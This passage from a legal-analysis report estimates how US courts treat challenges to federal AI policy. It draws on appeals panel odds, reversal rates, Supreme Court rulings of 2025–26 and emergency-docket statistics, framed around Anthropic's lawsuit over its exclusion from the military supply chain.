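The 28 percent chance of a Republican-majority panel would rise to 42 percent if a Republican appointee replaced one of the court's seven Democratic appointees. Senior (semi-retired) judges also sit on panels, which changes the odds. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* describes a May 2026 defamation ruling by a panel that included Senior Judge Douglas Ginsburg, a Reagan appointee. Adding one Republican-appointed senior judge with a full caseload would raise the 28 percent to 36 percent, though senior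 judges often hear fewer cases.

### The panel that Anthropic drew

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on March 11, 2026, to suspend its exclusion from the military supply chain. Two days later, Judges Robert Wilkins, Katsas and Rao set the deadlines for briefs, according to the D.C. Circuit docket. Henderson had replaced Wilkins, an Obama appointee, by April 8, when the court refused the stay. The docket records no reason for the change.

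The change replaced the panel's only Democratic appointee with a third Republican one, Henderson, who became the one judge to take Anthropic's side. At the argument in May she called the designation "a spectacular overreach", AP reported, while Rao asked what basis the court had for second-guessing the Secretary. Judged by party alone, the change would have hurt Anthropic, lowering its chance of winning from about 11 percent to about 5 percent at the 2025 voting rates.

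Henderson's dissent should not have been very surprising, since judges appointed by Republican presidents before Trump voted against the administration about a third of the time in 2025. But she did not persuade Katsas or Rao, even though Democratic appointees held a majority on the full court, which gives a dissenter some leverage under the exposure theory. Wilkins could have changed the result only by persuading one of those two.

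The three judges who refused the stay also heard the main case. Anthropic therefore had no chance of drawing a more sympathetic panel between April and September, and its odds at the two stages were closely linked.

It makes sense for a future plaintiff to count Henderson separately from Trump's three appointees. She sits on 24 of the 46 panels with a Republican-appointed majority, and on 21 of those she and a Democratic appointee could outvote the third judge. Panels with at least two Trump appointees are the least favorable to a challenger. They make up 25 of the 165 possible panels, so a challenger has about a 15 percent chance of drawing one, as Anthropic did.

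## Reversal rates and final Supreme Court rulings

A challenger who wins in a lower court can still lose if the government appeals. The usual measure of that risk is the reversal rate, the share of reviewed decisions that a higher court overturns. The Supreme Court overturns about three quarters of the decisions it reviews, while the courts of appeals overturn about one in thirteen.

### Why the two rates are so far apart

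The courts of appeals have to decide every proper appeal, including many weak ones, and they largely defer to trial judges and agencies on the facts. The Supreme Court picks its cases. It takes some to settle disagreements between circuits, but justices who think a lower court got the law right often have little reason to hear the case.

Truscott and Feldman (2025), in *Final Stat Pack for the 2024-25 term*, counted 59 Supreme Court decisions reviewing federal appeals courts, 44 of them reversals. U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website, gives the figures for the courts of appeals in the year to September 2025:

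| Court and type of case | Decisions | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court, 2024–25 term | 59 | 74.6% |
| Courts of appeals, all appeals | 21,710 | 7.9% |
| Civil cases involving the federal government | 1,363 | 11.4% |
| Reviews of agency decisions | 2,454 | 6.2% |
| D.C. Circuit, civil cases involving the government | 162 | 11.1% |
| D.C. Circuit, reviews of agency decisions | 86 | 15.1% |

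The two civil rows exclude prisoners' petitions. The figures for the courts of appeals exclude the Federal Circuit, a specialized court. They also count partial reversals as affirmances, so they understate how often an appeal changes at least part of a decision.

The agency figures matter to companies that sue directly in a court of appeals, as Anthropic did. Immigration cases make up much of the national total. The Ninth Circuit decided 1,256 of the 2,454 agency cases and overturned 4.3 percent of them. The D.C. Circuit mostly reviews regulators, so its 15 percent rate is a better starting point for estimating an AI company's chances. That rate comes from only 86 cases, so the underlying rate could plausibly be from 9 to 24 percent.

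Even 24 percent is well below the roughly even odds that judges' voting records imply. The official count includes routine petitions that any panel would reject. The voting studies use published opinions in contested fields or cases about this president's policies, which are more like a dispute over AI and the military.

The D.C. Circuit's overall reversal rate in the same official table is misleading. It is 36.1 percent, more than four times the national rate, because the court overturned 153 of 176 criminal judgments. It probably did so because President Trump had pardoned the January 6 defendants while their appeals were pending. If so, the rate has almost nothing to do with how well the trial judges applied the law.

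Appeals courts overturn or suspend rulings against the current administration much more often than the average ruling. Law360's *In First Year, Trump Lost Most Cases But Often Won Appeals* reports that the administration lost nearly twice as often as it won, but did better when it appealed. In the New York Times count for 2025, appeals courts sided with the administration 51 percent of the time. If the government brought most of those appeals, the courts overturned or suspended about half of the rulings they reviewed, more than four times the 11.4 percent rate for ordinary civil cases involving the government.

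The Supreme Court's reversal rate also depends on how researchers count. Truscott and Feldman include several rulings on emergency applications, and they count *Trump v. CASA*, the 2025 decision limiting nationwide injunctions, three times because it came from three circuits. Counting it once lowers the rate slightly, to 73.7 percent. Ballotpedia puts the average since 2007 at 71.4 percent.

The rate may have fallen since. Overley (2026), in *After Tense Terms, Hints Of High Court Harmony With Circuits*, reports that the justices faulted appeals courts less often in 2025–26. But they reversed more often without hearing argument. Vladeck, in *Bonus 232*, counted eight of these summary reversals by June 2026, compared with two in the whole previous term and none the term before.

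### From 75 percent to one in five hundred

To find the chance that the Supreme Court will overturn a given appeals ruling, multiply the chance that it takes the case by the chance that it reverses a case it has taken. Without the Federal Circuit, Truscott and Feldman's count falls to 56 decisions and 42 reversals. Then:

- 56 ÷ 21,710 = 0.26 percent of appeals rulings reach a Supreme Court decision.
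- 42 ÷ 56 = 75 percent of those end in reversal.
- 0.26 percent × 75 percent = 0.19 percent, or about one ruling in 517.

The two counts cover slightly different periods, so the result is approximate, but no reasonable correction would make it large. On average, a party that wins in a court of appeals is very unlikely to have that win reversed by the Supreme Court. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026) accordingly says that those courts "frequently act as the final arbiters" of the law in their regions.

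The risk of reversal rises once the losing party asks the Supreme Court for review. Ballotpedia's *SCOTUS case reversal rates (2007 Present)* reports 7,000 to 8,000 petitions a term. If the Court takes about 60 of 7,500 and reverses three quarters of them, about 0.6 percent of petitions lead to a reversal.

A major ruling against a president is in a different position. The Solicitor General, who represents the government at the Supreme Court, chooses which losses to take there, and the justices seldom leave a lower court's rejection of an important national policy unreviewed. In 2025–26 the Court ruled on six major disputes in which lower courts had gone against the administration. It sided with the government in three, on the dismissal of agency heads, asylum at the border and protected status for Haitians and Syrians. It left the lower courts' result in place in the other three, on tariffs,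 birthright citizenship and the Federal Reserve. The table combines that 50 percent with an assumed 60 percent chance that the Court takes the case:

| | Average appeals ruling | Ruling against a major presidential policy |
|---|---|---|
| The Supreme Court takes the case | 0.26% | 60% (assumed) |
| It reverses, having taken the case | 75% | 50% |
| Chance of reversal | 0.19% | 30% |

The result is only as reliable as the 60 percent figure. The 50 percent figure comes from only six disputes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 88 percent. But even if the Court took only one such case in five, the risk would be 10 percent, about fifty times the average.

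The administration does not take most of its defeats to the Supreme Court. Epps (2026), in *The Solicitor General's Utility Function*, quotes the former FBI director James Comey's estimate that the administration takes "a couple dozen out of hundreds of cases" there. It would probably not appeal a ruling on a small AI grant program to the Court.

The two sides of the Anthropic litigation therefore have different odds of Supreme Court review. If the Ninth Circuit upheld Judge Lin's ruling, the government could ask the Court to hear the case and would have a good chance of success. If Anthropic sought review of the D.C. Circuit's ruling, it would be a private petitioner and would have to rely on the importance of the case and any conflict between the two appeals courts.

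### How often presidents win

Presidents used to win most of their Supreme Court cases. *The Decline of Supreme Court Deference to the President* (Epstein and Posner, 2018) found that their dominance peaked under Ronald Reagan and then declined. An earlier version, *The End of Supreme Court Deference to the President?*, covered 84 terms and 13 presidents and put the long-run win rate at nearly two thirds.

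Epstein has updated the work twice. Her *Trump has the worst record at the Supreme Court of any modern president* covered most of Trump's first term. She and Rebecca Brown then examined the terms from 1937 to 2021 in a study that ABA Journal's *Trump administration had worst Supreme Court record since at least FDR years* summarizes. They used argued cases that raised questions of presidential power, including those in which an agency was a party.

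| President | Epstein's work, 2017 to 2020 | Epstein and Brown, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Nearly two thirds | 65.2% |
| Reagan | Nearly 80% | – |
| Obama | 50.5% | 52.4% |
| Trump, first term | 47% | 43.5% |
| Biden, to mid-2022 | – | 56.5% |

Epstein and Brown also looked separately at high-stakes cases, those that appear in constitutional law textbooks or made the front page of the New York Times. Under Chief Justice John Roberts, presidents won only 35 percent of them. Justices supported the president who had appointed them in 58 percent of these cases, compared with 36 percent for other justices. Trump appointed three of the nine current justices.

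The reasons for the decline are uncertain. In *The decline of supreme court deference to presidents*, Posner rejects two obvious explanations: a growing ideological distance between presidents and the median justice, and a Court fighting back against presidential overreach. He thinks the Court itself may have been overreaching, or private parties may now be hiring specialist Supreme Court lawyers who can match the government's. If the second theory is right, a wealthy AI developer benefits more than a small civil society group.

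Counting individual votes gives a similar picture. Feldman's *How deferential is the Roberts court to presidential power?* found that justices on the Roberts Court supported the United States in 49.39 percent of their votes through the 2024–25 term, compared with 63.01 percent on the preceding Rehnquist Court. The Roberts Court justices were more supportive under Republican presidents. But Feldman counted only cases in which the United States itself was the named party. He left out emergency orders and suits naming the president or a cabinet secretary, which include most of the legal disputes over Trump's agenda.

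For Trump's second term, the only large set of results so far consists of temporary orders. The administration had an 88 percent success rate at the Supreme Court in 2025, according to a Times tally reproduced by prorevnews. *Trump's historic year of Supreme Court victories*, in the Washington Examiner, reports that the justices decided only one of the administration's cases after full argument that year.

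The government's record in 2025–26 was more ordinary. ABA Journal's *Supreme Court expanded Trump's power but was unwilling to go as far* counts two wins and three losses in final rulings. However, one of those losses, over sending the National Guard to Chicago, was an emergency order, and the count omits the government's win on protected status. The corrected count is three wins and two losses. Five cases are too few to tell whether a president wins 40 percent or 60 percent of the time, but nothing here suggests a return to Reagan's record.

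### The rulings of 2025–26 and what they mean for AI

| Ruling in 2026 | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs, *Learning Resources v. Trump*, February 20 | 6–3 | Against the government |
| Asylum at the border, *Mullin v. Al Otro Lado*, June 25 | 6–3 | For the government |
| Protected status, *Mullin v. Doe*, June 25 | 6–3 | For the government |
| Agency heads, *Trump v. Slaughter*, June 29 | 6–3 | For the government |
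| Federal Reserve, *Trump v. Cook*, June 29 | 5–4 | Against the government, for now |
| Birthright citizenship, *Trump v. Barbara*, June 30 | 6–3 | Against the government |

The votes and results come from Bomboy (2026), in *The Supreme Court in Review*. The new term had added no final rulings by late November. The only two opinions in the Supreme Court's *Opinions of the Court* for 2026–27 concerned emergency applications.

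The tariff case is probably the most useful of the six to people challenging AI policy. President Trump had used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 to impose tariffs of at least 10 percent on imports from every trading partner and up to 145 percent on some Chinese goods, according to the American Society of International Law. The act lets a president regulate imports in an emergency but does not mention tariffs. Roberts wrote that the government's reading would be "a transformative expansion" of presidential power. Justice Brett Kavanaugh dissented, arguing that the text, historical practice and precedent all supported the president. E&E News' *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs* connects the ruling to the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear authorization from Congress to use powers of vast economic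 or political importance.

AI policy often relies on statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes. If Hegseth had carried out his threat to make Anthropic supply Claude under the Defense Production Act, the company could have raised the same objection that defeated the tariffs. That objection is weaker when one department excludes one supplier, because choosing what to buy is an ordinary power. The tariff ruling also poses little threat to restrictions like those President Biden placed on American investment in Chinese AI in 2023. He used the same 1977 act, but it expressly allows presidents to block certain foreign transactions.

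*Slaughter* strengthened the president's control over the agencies that carry out AI policy. Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission without any of the causes the law required. The Court held that this restriction on removal was unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had upheld it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of similar commissions without cause.

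Members of the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission now have much less protection if they refuse a task in the December 2025 order on state AI laws because they think it is unlawful. But the agencies gained no new powers over AI companies or states, so a court can still strike down their actions. *Slaughter* would also make it hard for Congress to create an independent AI regulator, because the president could probably dismiss the regulator's members at will if they could write rules for companies or sue them.

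The Court left open whether a president can directly remove a lower-ranking official appointed by someone else. Shira Perlmutter is probably such an official, since the Librarian of Congress fills her post. *Slaughter* therefore helps the government's general argument against her but does not settle the case.

The Supreme Court decided only that Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, could keep her job while her lawsuit continued, because the government had not shown that it was likely to win. The Congressional Research Service describes the decision more broadly, as upholding her legal protection because the Federal Reserve has a "distinct historical tradition". A new AI agency would have no such tradition.

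The birthright citizenship ruling bears less directly on AI. Trump had ordered the government to deny citizenship to children born in the United States to parents who were there unlawfully or temporarily. Five justices held that the order violated the Constitution, while Kavanaugh thought it violated only a statute. The National Constitution Center's *In birthright citizenship opinions, a major constitutional disagreement* explains that the difference matters because Congress could change the statute but not the constitutional rule. Similarly, if a court finds that a supply chain law does not cover a company like Anthropic, Congress can broaden the law, but it can't authorize retaliation for protected speech.

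*Mullin v. Doe* favors the government in a different way. The justices held that courts could review the decision to end protected status for Haitians and Syrians only on constitutional grounds. Export controls on AI chips have some similar statutory protection from review.

The ABA Journal article gives several explanations for the overall pattern. Aziz Huq, a law professor, thinks the conservative majority supports Trump until he departs from traditional conservative positions, such as free trade. Ilya Shapiro of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, attributes the results to how the justices read legal texts, and says Trump lost when he tried to change the law on his own or take over Congress's role. Huq's theory does not clearly predict the outcome of Anthropic's case, because traditional conservatives tend to favor both private enterprise and deference to the military.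 Under Shapiro's explanation, the outcome would probably depend mainly on the wording of the statute.

Leah Litman, another law professor, says that when the Court has ruled against Trump in his second term, it has never called a stated reason false, unlike in *Department of Commerce v. New York*, the 2019 census case. That should worry challengers who rely on officials' motives. The dissenters in *Mullin v. Doe* cited Trump's remarks about Haitians as evidence of racial motive, but the majority called the policy race-neutral. Lin's retaliation ruling depends on disbelieving the government's explanation, so her narrower finding that section 3252 does not cover Anthropic may be easier to defend before these justices.

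### Do temporary rulings predict the final ones?

Three disputes from the second term have had both a temporary and a later, more conclusive ruling from the Supreme Court:

| Dispute | Temporary ruling for | Later ruling for | Same winner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal of Slaughter | Government, 2025 | Government, June 2026 | Yes |
| Birthright citizenship | Government, June 2025 | Challengers, June 2026 | No |
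| Speeches by immigration judges | Challengers, December 2025 | Government, May 2026 | No |

The same side won both times in only one of the three disputes, but the count depends on what qualifies as a dispute. In two other orders in 2025, the justices let Trump keep members of three other agencies out of office, and *Slaughter* very probably settles those cases in his favor. Counting those two orders as disputes, the same side won both times in three out of five.

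The content of each temporary ruling is more informative than the tally. When the Court suspended the reinstatement of a National Labor Relations Board member in 2025, it said the government was likely to show that the board exercised considerable executive power. That was a prediction about the merits, and the Court followed the same reasoning in *Slaughter* a year later.

In the birthright dispute, the 2025 ruling in *CASA* concerned how widely a judge's injunction could apply and left the legality of the order for later. The immigration judges challenged a rule requiring them to get permission to give speeches about their work. Washington Examiner's *Trump faces more tough decisions at the Supreme Court after winning streak snaps* reports that the Court refused the government a stay because the government had not yet shown irreparable harm, and invited it to try again. Five months later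 the justices reversed the appeals ruling that had revived the lawsuit, according to a SCOTUSblog report reposted by Clean Up City of St. Augustine (2026). Neither final ruling contradicted any earlier statement by the Court about who was right.

No such comparison is possible for the tariffs or Cook, because the Supreme Court issued no temporary ruling on the tariffs and has issued no final ruling in Cook's case. In the Anthropic litigation, each lower court ultimately ruled for the side it had first favored. Lin's August ruling was predictable because she had already found, in her March injunction, that the company was likely to win. The D.C. Circuit's April order left the legal questions open, so it gave Anthropic much less reason to expect defeat in September.

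## Emergency rulings: how often the government wins and how fast

When a judge blocks a federal policy, the government can ask a higher court for a stay, which suspends the judge's order during the appeal. In 2025 the Supreme Court granted seven in eight of the Trump administration requests it decided. Those requests covered only a small share of the government's losses, and in 2026 the government made fewer of them and probably won less often. But getting a stay takes weeks and a final ruling takes many months, so the stay often determines what happens in practice.

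### How the government gets a ruling suspended

The usual route has four steps:

1. The government appeals and asks the district judge to suspend the order. The judge has just ruled against it, so this is often a formality.
2. It asks the court of appeals for a stay, and a panel of three judges decides.
3. If the panel refuses, the government applies to the Supreme Court. The application goes to the justice responsible for that circuit, who can ask the other side to respond, and then either rules alone or refers the request to all nine justices.
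4. Five votes are enough to grant a stay. It normally lasts until the appeal is over and the Supreme Court has either declined to hear the case or decided it.

At the second and third steps, a court can also issue an administrative stay. Supreme Court Report's *Emergency Applications*, an online tracker, defines this as a justice's temporary order that pauses the lower court's ruling while the application is under consideration. Because the order doesn't decide the request, the court doesn't have to find that the government is likely to win. Most administrative stays last only days, but one that Chief Justice Roberts issued in April 2025 kept two dismissed officials out of office for about six weeks, until the full Court granted a longer stay. Justice Amy Coney Barrett had warned a year earlier that an administrative stay could last long enough to function as a stay pending appeal.

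A dispute over mail voting in 2026 followed the usual route. The president had told federal agencies to send states lists of citizens of voting age and to propose new rules for mailed ballots. A group of states sued in Massachusetts within days and won, and the First Circuit refused the government a stay. The Supreme Court granted one on August 24 in *Trump v. California* (2026). The vote was 6 to 3, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump to implement key parts of order restricting mail voting*. The majority held that the states probably had no standing because the order gave instructions only to federal officials. It did not rule that the order was lawful. If a state challenged the December 2025 order on AI laws before losing any money, the government could make the same argument.

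### What the win rates count

The fullest data come from Taraleigh Davis, who compiles them for SCOTUSblog. She leaves out death penalty cases, routine procedural requests and requests that an applicant refiled with a second justice, and calls the rest "substantive". In the 2024–25 term the administration filed 27 of the 55 substantive applications. It won 19 of the 21 that had a clear outcome, in an average of 21 days.

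The grant rate Davis reports for all applicants rose as she updated her count. *What the emergency docket actually looks like*, written in August 2025 before the term was over, reported that the Court had granted 44 percent of substantive requests. An early version of her *Interim Relief Docket Stat Pack for the 2024-25 term* gave 49 percent. *Introducing the Interim Relief Docket Stat Pack* (January 2026) gives 53 percent, which matches the 26 grants among 49 requests in her list of cases.

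That list contains only 25 applications that the administration filed after Trump took office, of which the Court granted 19 and denied one. The second denial in her count is probably *Trump v. New York*, which Trump filed as a private citizen before his inauguration to delay his sentencing in a criminal case. The correction barely changes the government's success rate, which is still far higher than that of all other applicants on the list, who together won 7 of 28.

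The list also casts doubt on Davis's finding that the Court resolved the administration's requests nearly twice as fast as others. The other requests took 36 days on average, but eight of them concerned a single environmental rule and took about 80 days each. Without those eight, the average falls to about 19 days, which means the administration got fast rulings, but no faster than other applicants with urgent requests.

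Other organizations have published lower success rates:

| Count | Period | What counts as a win | Government's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis | 2024–25 term | Relief in a case with a clear outcome | 19 of 21 (90%) |
| Ballotpedia's *U.S. Supreme Court has granted 83% of the Trump administration’s requests* (2025) | To October 1, 2025 | A full grant | 19 of 23 (83%) |
| Brennan Center's *Supreme Court Abuse of the Shadow Docket Under Trump* (2026) | To March 3, 2026 | A ruling in the administration's favor | 80% |
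| Bloomberg Law's *Trump Reigns Supreme in High Court Emergency Docket Decisions* (2026) | January 20, 2025, to January 20, 2026 | An order favorable to Trump, whoever asked for it | 21 of 27 (78%) |

The Brennan Center, a legal institute critical of the administration, counts only the administration's requests. Bloomberg Law also counts requests from the administration's opponents, such as one by Venezuelan detainees who persuaded the Court to stop their deportation. It puts three orders in a separate "mixed" category, which lowers the success rate further.

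Executive Functions' *SCOTUS Interim Orders on Executive Action (2025)* lists each order with its date and result, which makes it possible to see how much these choices matter:

| Method, for orders issued in 2025 | Government wins | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Government requests that the Court decided | 21 of 24 | 88% |
| Add the detainees' successful request | 21 of 25 | 84% |
| Stop counting two partial wins as wins | 19 of 25 | 76% |
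| Count two postponed requests as defeats | 19 of 27 | 70% |

The government's two partial wins involved deportations. In one, the Court lifted a judge's order but required the government to give detainees the notice it had tried to avoid. In the other, the Court told the government to "facilitate" the return of Kilmar Abrego Garcia, who had been wrongly deported. Vladeck counts both as losses on the main question.

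The postponed requests concerned Lisa Cook of the Federal Reserve and Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, who both stayed in their jobs while the government waited for an answer. Richard Re, a Harvard law professor, told Bloomberg Law that such delays are "a form of defeat for the administration". That view makes sense for someone in Perlmutter's position, who mainly needs to keep working. The government won 70 percent of the time even if the delays count as defeats.

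### Fewer requests in 2026, and probably fewer wins

In April 2026, NBC News' *Why Trump's winning streak at the Supreme Court came to an abrupt end* reported that the president was making fewer emergency appeals, and the filing counts support this. The administration had filed 32 applications by December 23, 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *Supreme Court emergency orders related to the Trump administration, 2025* (2025), and 33 by early March. It filed its 41st on September 28, according to Walker's *Trump leans on SCOTUS shadow docket more than Biden, Obama and Bush combined* (2026). That is nine applications in almost nine months, about a third of the 2025 pace, but still a higher rate than under the Biden administration, which filed 19 in four years.

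It is harder to tell how far the success rate fell, because no complete count of the government's results for the 2025–26 term seems to exist. Vladeck (2026), in *255. Closing the Book on OT2025*, gives final figures for all applicants. The full Court ruled on 133 applications and granted 21, compared with 140 and 31 the term before. At least six of those rulings were on major government requests:

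| Dispute in the 2025–26 term | Date | Result for the government |
|---|---|---|
| Sex markers on passports | November 2025 | Won |
| Speeches by immigration judges | December 2025 | Lost |
| National Guard in Illinois | December 2025 | Lost |
| Dismissal of Cook | June 2026 | Lost |
| Mail voting | August 2026 | Won |
| Deportation to third countries | September 2026 | Won |

Supreme Court Report also puts the government's success rate at about half, with 6 grants in 12 rulings over the twelve months to October 2026. Its figures may be too low because it collects results automatically from the Court's docket and seems to miss some wins. For docket numbers from the 2024–25 term, it shows 10 successful federal requests, while Davis's list has at least 13. But both sources indicate a real fall from 2025's rate of 88 percent.

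The government's losses may have discouraged it from asking for emergency relief. After the National Guard ruling, The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Says Never Mind on the National Guard* (2026) raised the possibility that the administration would turn to the Supreme Court less readily. The first year also produced an unusual number of new policies, many of which had already been through the courts by 2026. The decline may be temporary, because the last two wins in the table came only 36 days apart. In the new term, the government lost again on November 2, when the justices refused it an injunction against California, according to the Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026). That request was more ambitious than asking for a stay of a ruling against the government, because it sought an order against a state.

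### Stays in the courts of appeals

There appears to be no published count of how often the courts of appeals grant the government a stay. The closest figure comes from the New York Times, which found that those courts sided with the administration 51 percent of the time in 2025, counting stays and final rulings together. Results also depend heavily on which judges are on the panel. Trump's appointees supported him in 88 percent of their votes on stays pending appeal.

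Tallies of Supreme Court emergency rulings leave out some of the government's wins in lower courts. In March 2025 the D.C. Circuit suspended an order that had kept Hampton Dellinger, the head of an agency that protects federal whistleblowers, in his job. He dropped his lawsuit, and the Supreme Court dismissed the government's emergency request as moot. In August the government withdrew another request to the Supreme Court, this one about foreign aid, after the D.C. Circuit refused to rehear a case that a panel had decided in the government's favor. Neither case counts as a Supreme Court win, though the government got most of what it wanted in both.

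A company suing in Washington therefore faces a separate risk of a stay from the court of appeals. Bloomberg Law found four administration-policy cases that had a Trump appointee on the D.C. Circuit panel and later reached the Supreme Court. The Trump appointees would have ruled for the government in all four.

### Why the government wins so often

In June 2025 Vladeck argued that most of the justices had effectively stopped weighing the harm to each side and were only predicting who would win the case. If a dispute is close but the challengers would suffer much more from a wrong decision than the government would, the traditional test allows a judge to block the policy temporarily. A justice who looks only at the merits would let the policy go ahead if the government had even a 51 percent chance of winning. Lower courts still have to weigh the harms, so a judge can apply the test correctly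 and the Supreme Court can still lift the order.

The Brennan Center similarly complains that the Court has repeatedly granted stays when the only apparent harm to the government was a delay in carrying out its policy. Justice Sonia Sotomayor says her colleagues do consider harm, but believe that blocking an executive policy causes harm that can't easily be undone (Whitehurst 2026, *Trump administration's volume of emergency docket appeals 'unprecedented,' Sotomayor says*). If so, the government can meet the harm requirement in almost every case it brings.

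The Supreme Court has not entirely dropped the requirement that the government show irreparable harm. It refused a stay in the immigration judges' case because the government had not yet shown such harm, and its 2026 ruling on mail voting listed both irreparable harm and the balance of hardships as part of the test. Outsiders can't easily tell how much weight these factors carry, because written opinions accompanied only 31 percent of substantive applications in 2024–25. Justice Brett Kavanaugh has defended saying little, arguing that an early opinion could lock the Court into a position before it has heard the full case.

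The administration says it wins because lower courts keep getting the law wrong. A Justice Department spokesperson told Walker that its record reflects "how often lower courts have blocked lawful policies without justification", and that without quick relief any administration's priorities could spend years in litigation. The second point is strong because a president's term lasts only four years, so a judge who wrongly blocks a policy for two years keeps it from taking effect for half the term.

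Others attribute the win rate mainly to the Solicitor General taking only his strongest cases to the Supreme Court. Jack Goldsmith, a law professor who contributes to the same SCOTUSblog series as Epps, adds that the government leaves many injunctions in place because it expects to lose if it asks the Court to lift them, and that the Court deserves some credit for this.

A rough count supports the claim that the government is selective. Goldsmith cites the New York Times litigation tracker as of February 6, 2026. Courts had at least partly halted the administration's policies in more than 150 cases that were still going on, and plaintiffs had won 49 others outright. The tracker probably no longer lists a policy as halted once the Supreme Court has revived it, so the 21 grants from 2025 should be added back:

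- 150 + 49 + 21 = 220 cases that the government had lost at some point.
- 33 requests ÷ 220 = 15 percent that it took to the Supreme Court on an emergency basis.
- 21 grants ÷ 220 = about 10 percent in which the Supreme Court suspended the ruling.

Both percentages are slightly too high because the government sometimes filed more than one request in the same dispute, as it did with its three applications challenging the birthright citizenship injunctions. When a challenger wins in a lower court, the chance that the government will ask the Supreme Court for emergency relief and get it has been closer to one in ten, not 88 percent, though it is surely much higher for a policy the president cares about.

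But selection doesn't explain why this administration has won more often than its predecessors, which also chose their cases. Vladeck gives the earlier figures:

| Administration | Requests | Granted at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| Trump, first term | 41 | 28 (68%) |
| Biden | 19 | 10 (53%) |
| Trump, second term, decided in 2025 | 24 | 21 (88%) |

A gap as large as the one between Biden's record and that of Trump's second term would occur by chance less than one time in fifty. Biden's lawyers asked the Supreme Court for emergency relief fewer than five times a year, so they were not filing recklessly. They may have had weaker cases, or the courts that ruled against them may have been closer to the justices' own views. But a rule that treats every blocked policy as a serious harm should have helped Biden too, so his record suggests that a majority of the justices also found Trump's legal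 arguments more convincing.

Epps argues that the government's selectivity about which losses to appeal is puzzling. Suppose the government loses 100 cases and has an 80 percent chance of reversing 30 of them and a 30 percent chance of reversing the other 70. It can expect to win 24 if it appeals only the strong cases, but 45 if it appeals them all. A government that wanted as many policies as possible in force would therefore accept a lower win rate. Epps considers several explanations for why it doesn't, including limited staff and the Solicitor General's wish to protect his credibility, but finds none fully satisfying.

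Vladeck accepts much of the argument about selection. In his view, the government picks cases with a plausible procedural flaw, such as a plaintiff who may lack standing, a claim in the wrong court or an injunction that covers too many people. A justice can then grant a stay without endorsing the policy. He also suspects that some justices give way on such questions to save their authority for direct confrontations with the president. In a later paper, which he describes in *Bonus 186* (Vladeck 2025), he argues that they are trying to protect the Court's supremacy and that this is shortsighted.

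Both accounts of the win rate are partly right. The government's 88 percent success rate is a poor guide to the typical injunction, mainly because of selection. The justices' approach to harm and their sympathy for some of the government's arguments better explain why this administration outperformed earlier ones.

AI developers could occasionally benefit as courts weigh harms less in emergency rulings. In the Anthropic litigation, the D.C. Circuit refused a stay because it thought the balance of harms favored the military. If the court had looked only at the merits, it would have had to decide in April whether the exclusion was lawful, though the same three judges might well have ruled for the government anyway.

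Vladeck advises challengers to argue the merits fully at the first hearing and to answer likely procedural objections before the government raises them. Anthropic's suit in California was open to few such objections because the company was named in the order, could document lost customers and asked for relief for itself.

### When a temporary order settles the matter

Temporary orders can have permanent effects because people make decisions and funds can expire before a final judgment. In September 2025 a judge ordered the government to commit foreign aid funds that would expire on September 30, including $4 billion that the president wanted to cancel. The Supreme Court suspended the order four days before the deadline. It said this was not a final decision on the merits, but the suspension effectively let the government keep the money until its legal authority to spend it ran out.

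*An interim docket with long-term effects* (Howe, 2026) describes similar results in other fields. On May 6, 2025, the Court let the Defense Department enforce its ban on transgender service members, 12 days after the government asked. The trial judge then scheduled a trial for November 3, 2026, almost 18 months after the Court's order. By early 2026 many of the service members had already left, including the lead plaintiff, a naval aviator who said she had been "coerced" into a voluntary separation. In another case, the Court let the government end protected status for Venezuelans. An appeals court later held that ending it was unlawful, but a lawyer for the migrants estimated that by then the government had deported at least hundreds of people who probably could not return.

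A temporary order can also end a policy that the government expected to keep. In the Illinois National Guard case, the trial judge had issued only a temporary restraining order. Eight days after losing its request in that case, the administration said it would give up its deployments in Chicago, Portland and Los Angeles.

Temporary rulings can also turn out to be wrong. In 2022 the Supreme Court refused to suspend a ruling against President Biden's immigration enforcement priorities. Eleven months later it held that the states challenging them had never had standing, so a lawsuit that should have failed at the start had kept the government from using the policy in the meantime. Justice Kavanaugh, quoted by CBS News, has said that the Court will often decide the status of a major policy for the "several-year period before a final decision on the merits".

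### Court time and AI time

The 21-day average covers only the Supreme Court stage. The whole process, from the district judge's order to the justices' decision, took 8 days in one foreign aid dispute and 75 days in the National Guard case. Even 75 days is short compared with the time a ruling on the merits takes.

AI companies release new models faster than courts reach final rulings. Anthropic released four versions of Opus, then its most capable line of models, between May 2025 and February 2026: Opus 4, 4.1, 4.5 and 4.6. The releases were 86 days apart on average, or about 130 days if Opus 4.1 is excluded as a minor update.

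| Interval | Days |
|---|---|
| Average Supreme Court ruling on an administration request, 2024–25 term | 21 |
| D.C. Circuit's refusal of a stay, from Anthropic's filing | 30 |
| Average gap between Opus releases | 86 |
| Final ruling on most of Anthropic's claims in California, from filing | 171 |
| Pentagon's deadline for removing Claude, from its order | 180 |
| D.C. Circuit's merits ruling, from Anthropic's filing | 200 |
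| Final ruling on the dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter, from the Supreme Court's stay | 280 |
| Scheduled trial on transgender military service, from the Supreme Court's stay | 546 |

The D.C. Circuit could rule on a stay well before the Pentagon's deadline for removing Claude, but its merits ruling came about three weeks after that deadline. If Anthropic had won in September, the Department would already have had to replace the software, retrain its staff and perhaps sign contracts with competitors, and a court that cancels an unlawful exclusion can't easily make the customer switch back.

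A company releasing models at the average pace of Opus would put out two new ones in the 200 days that the D.C. Circuit took. Because judges normally look only at the agency's original record, they may spend months examining the risks of a model that customers no longer use. Such a delay does less damage when the dispute is about what a statute means, because the answer also applies to the next model.

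Delay can also help those challenging the government. The California injunction protected Anthropic from the wider bans for five months before Judge Lin's final ruling. In a market that changes every three months, the side with the temporary order may get most of the practical benefit of winning.

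## Who can sue, what judges will review and whom a ruling protects

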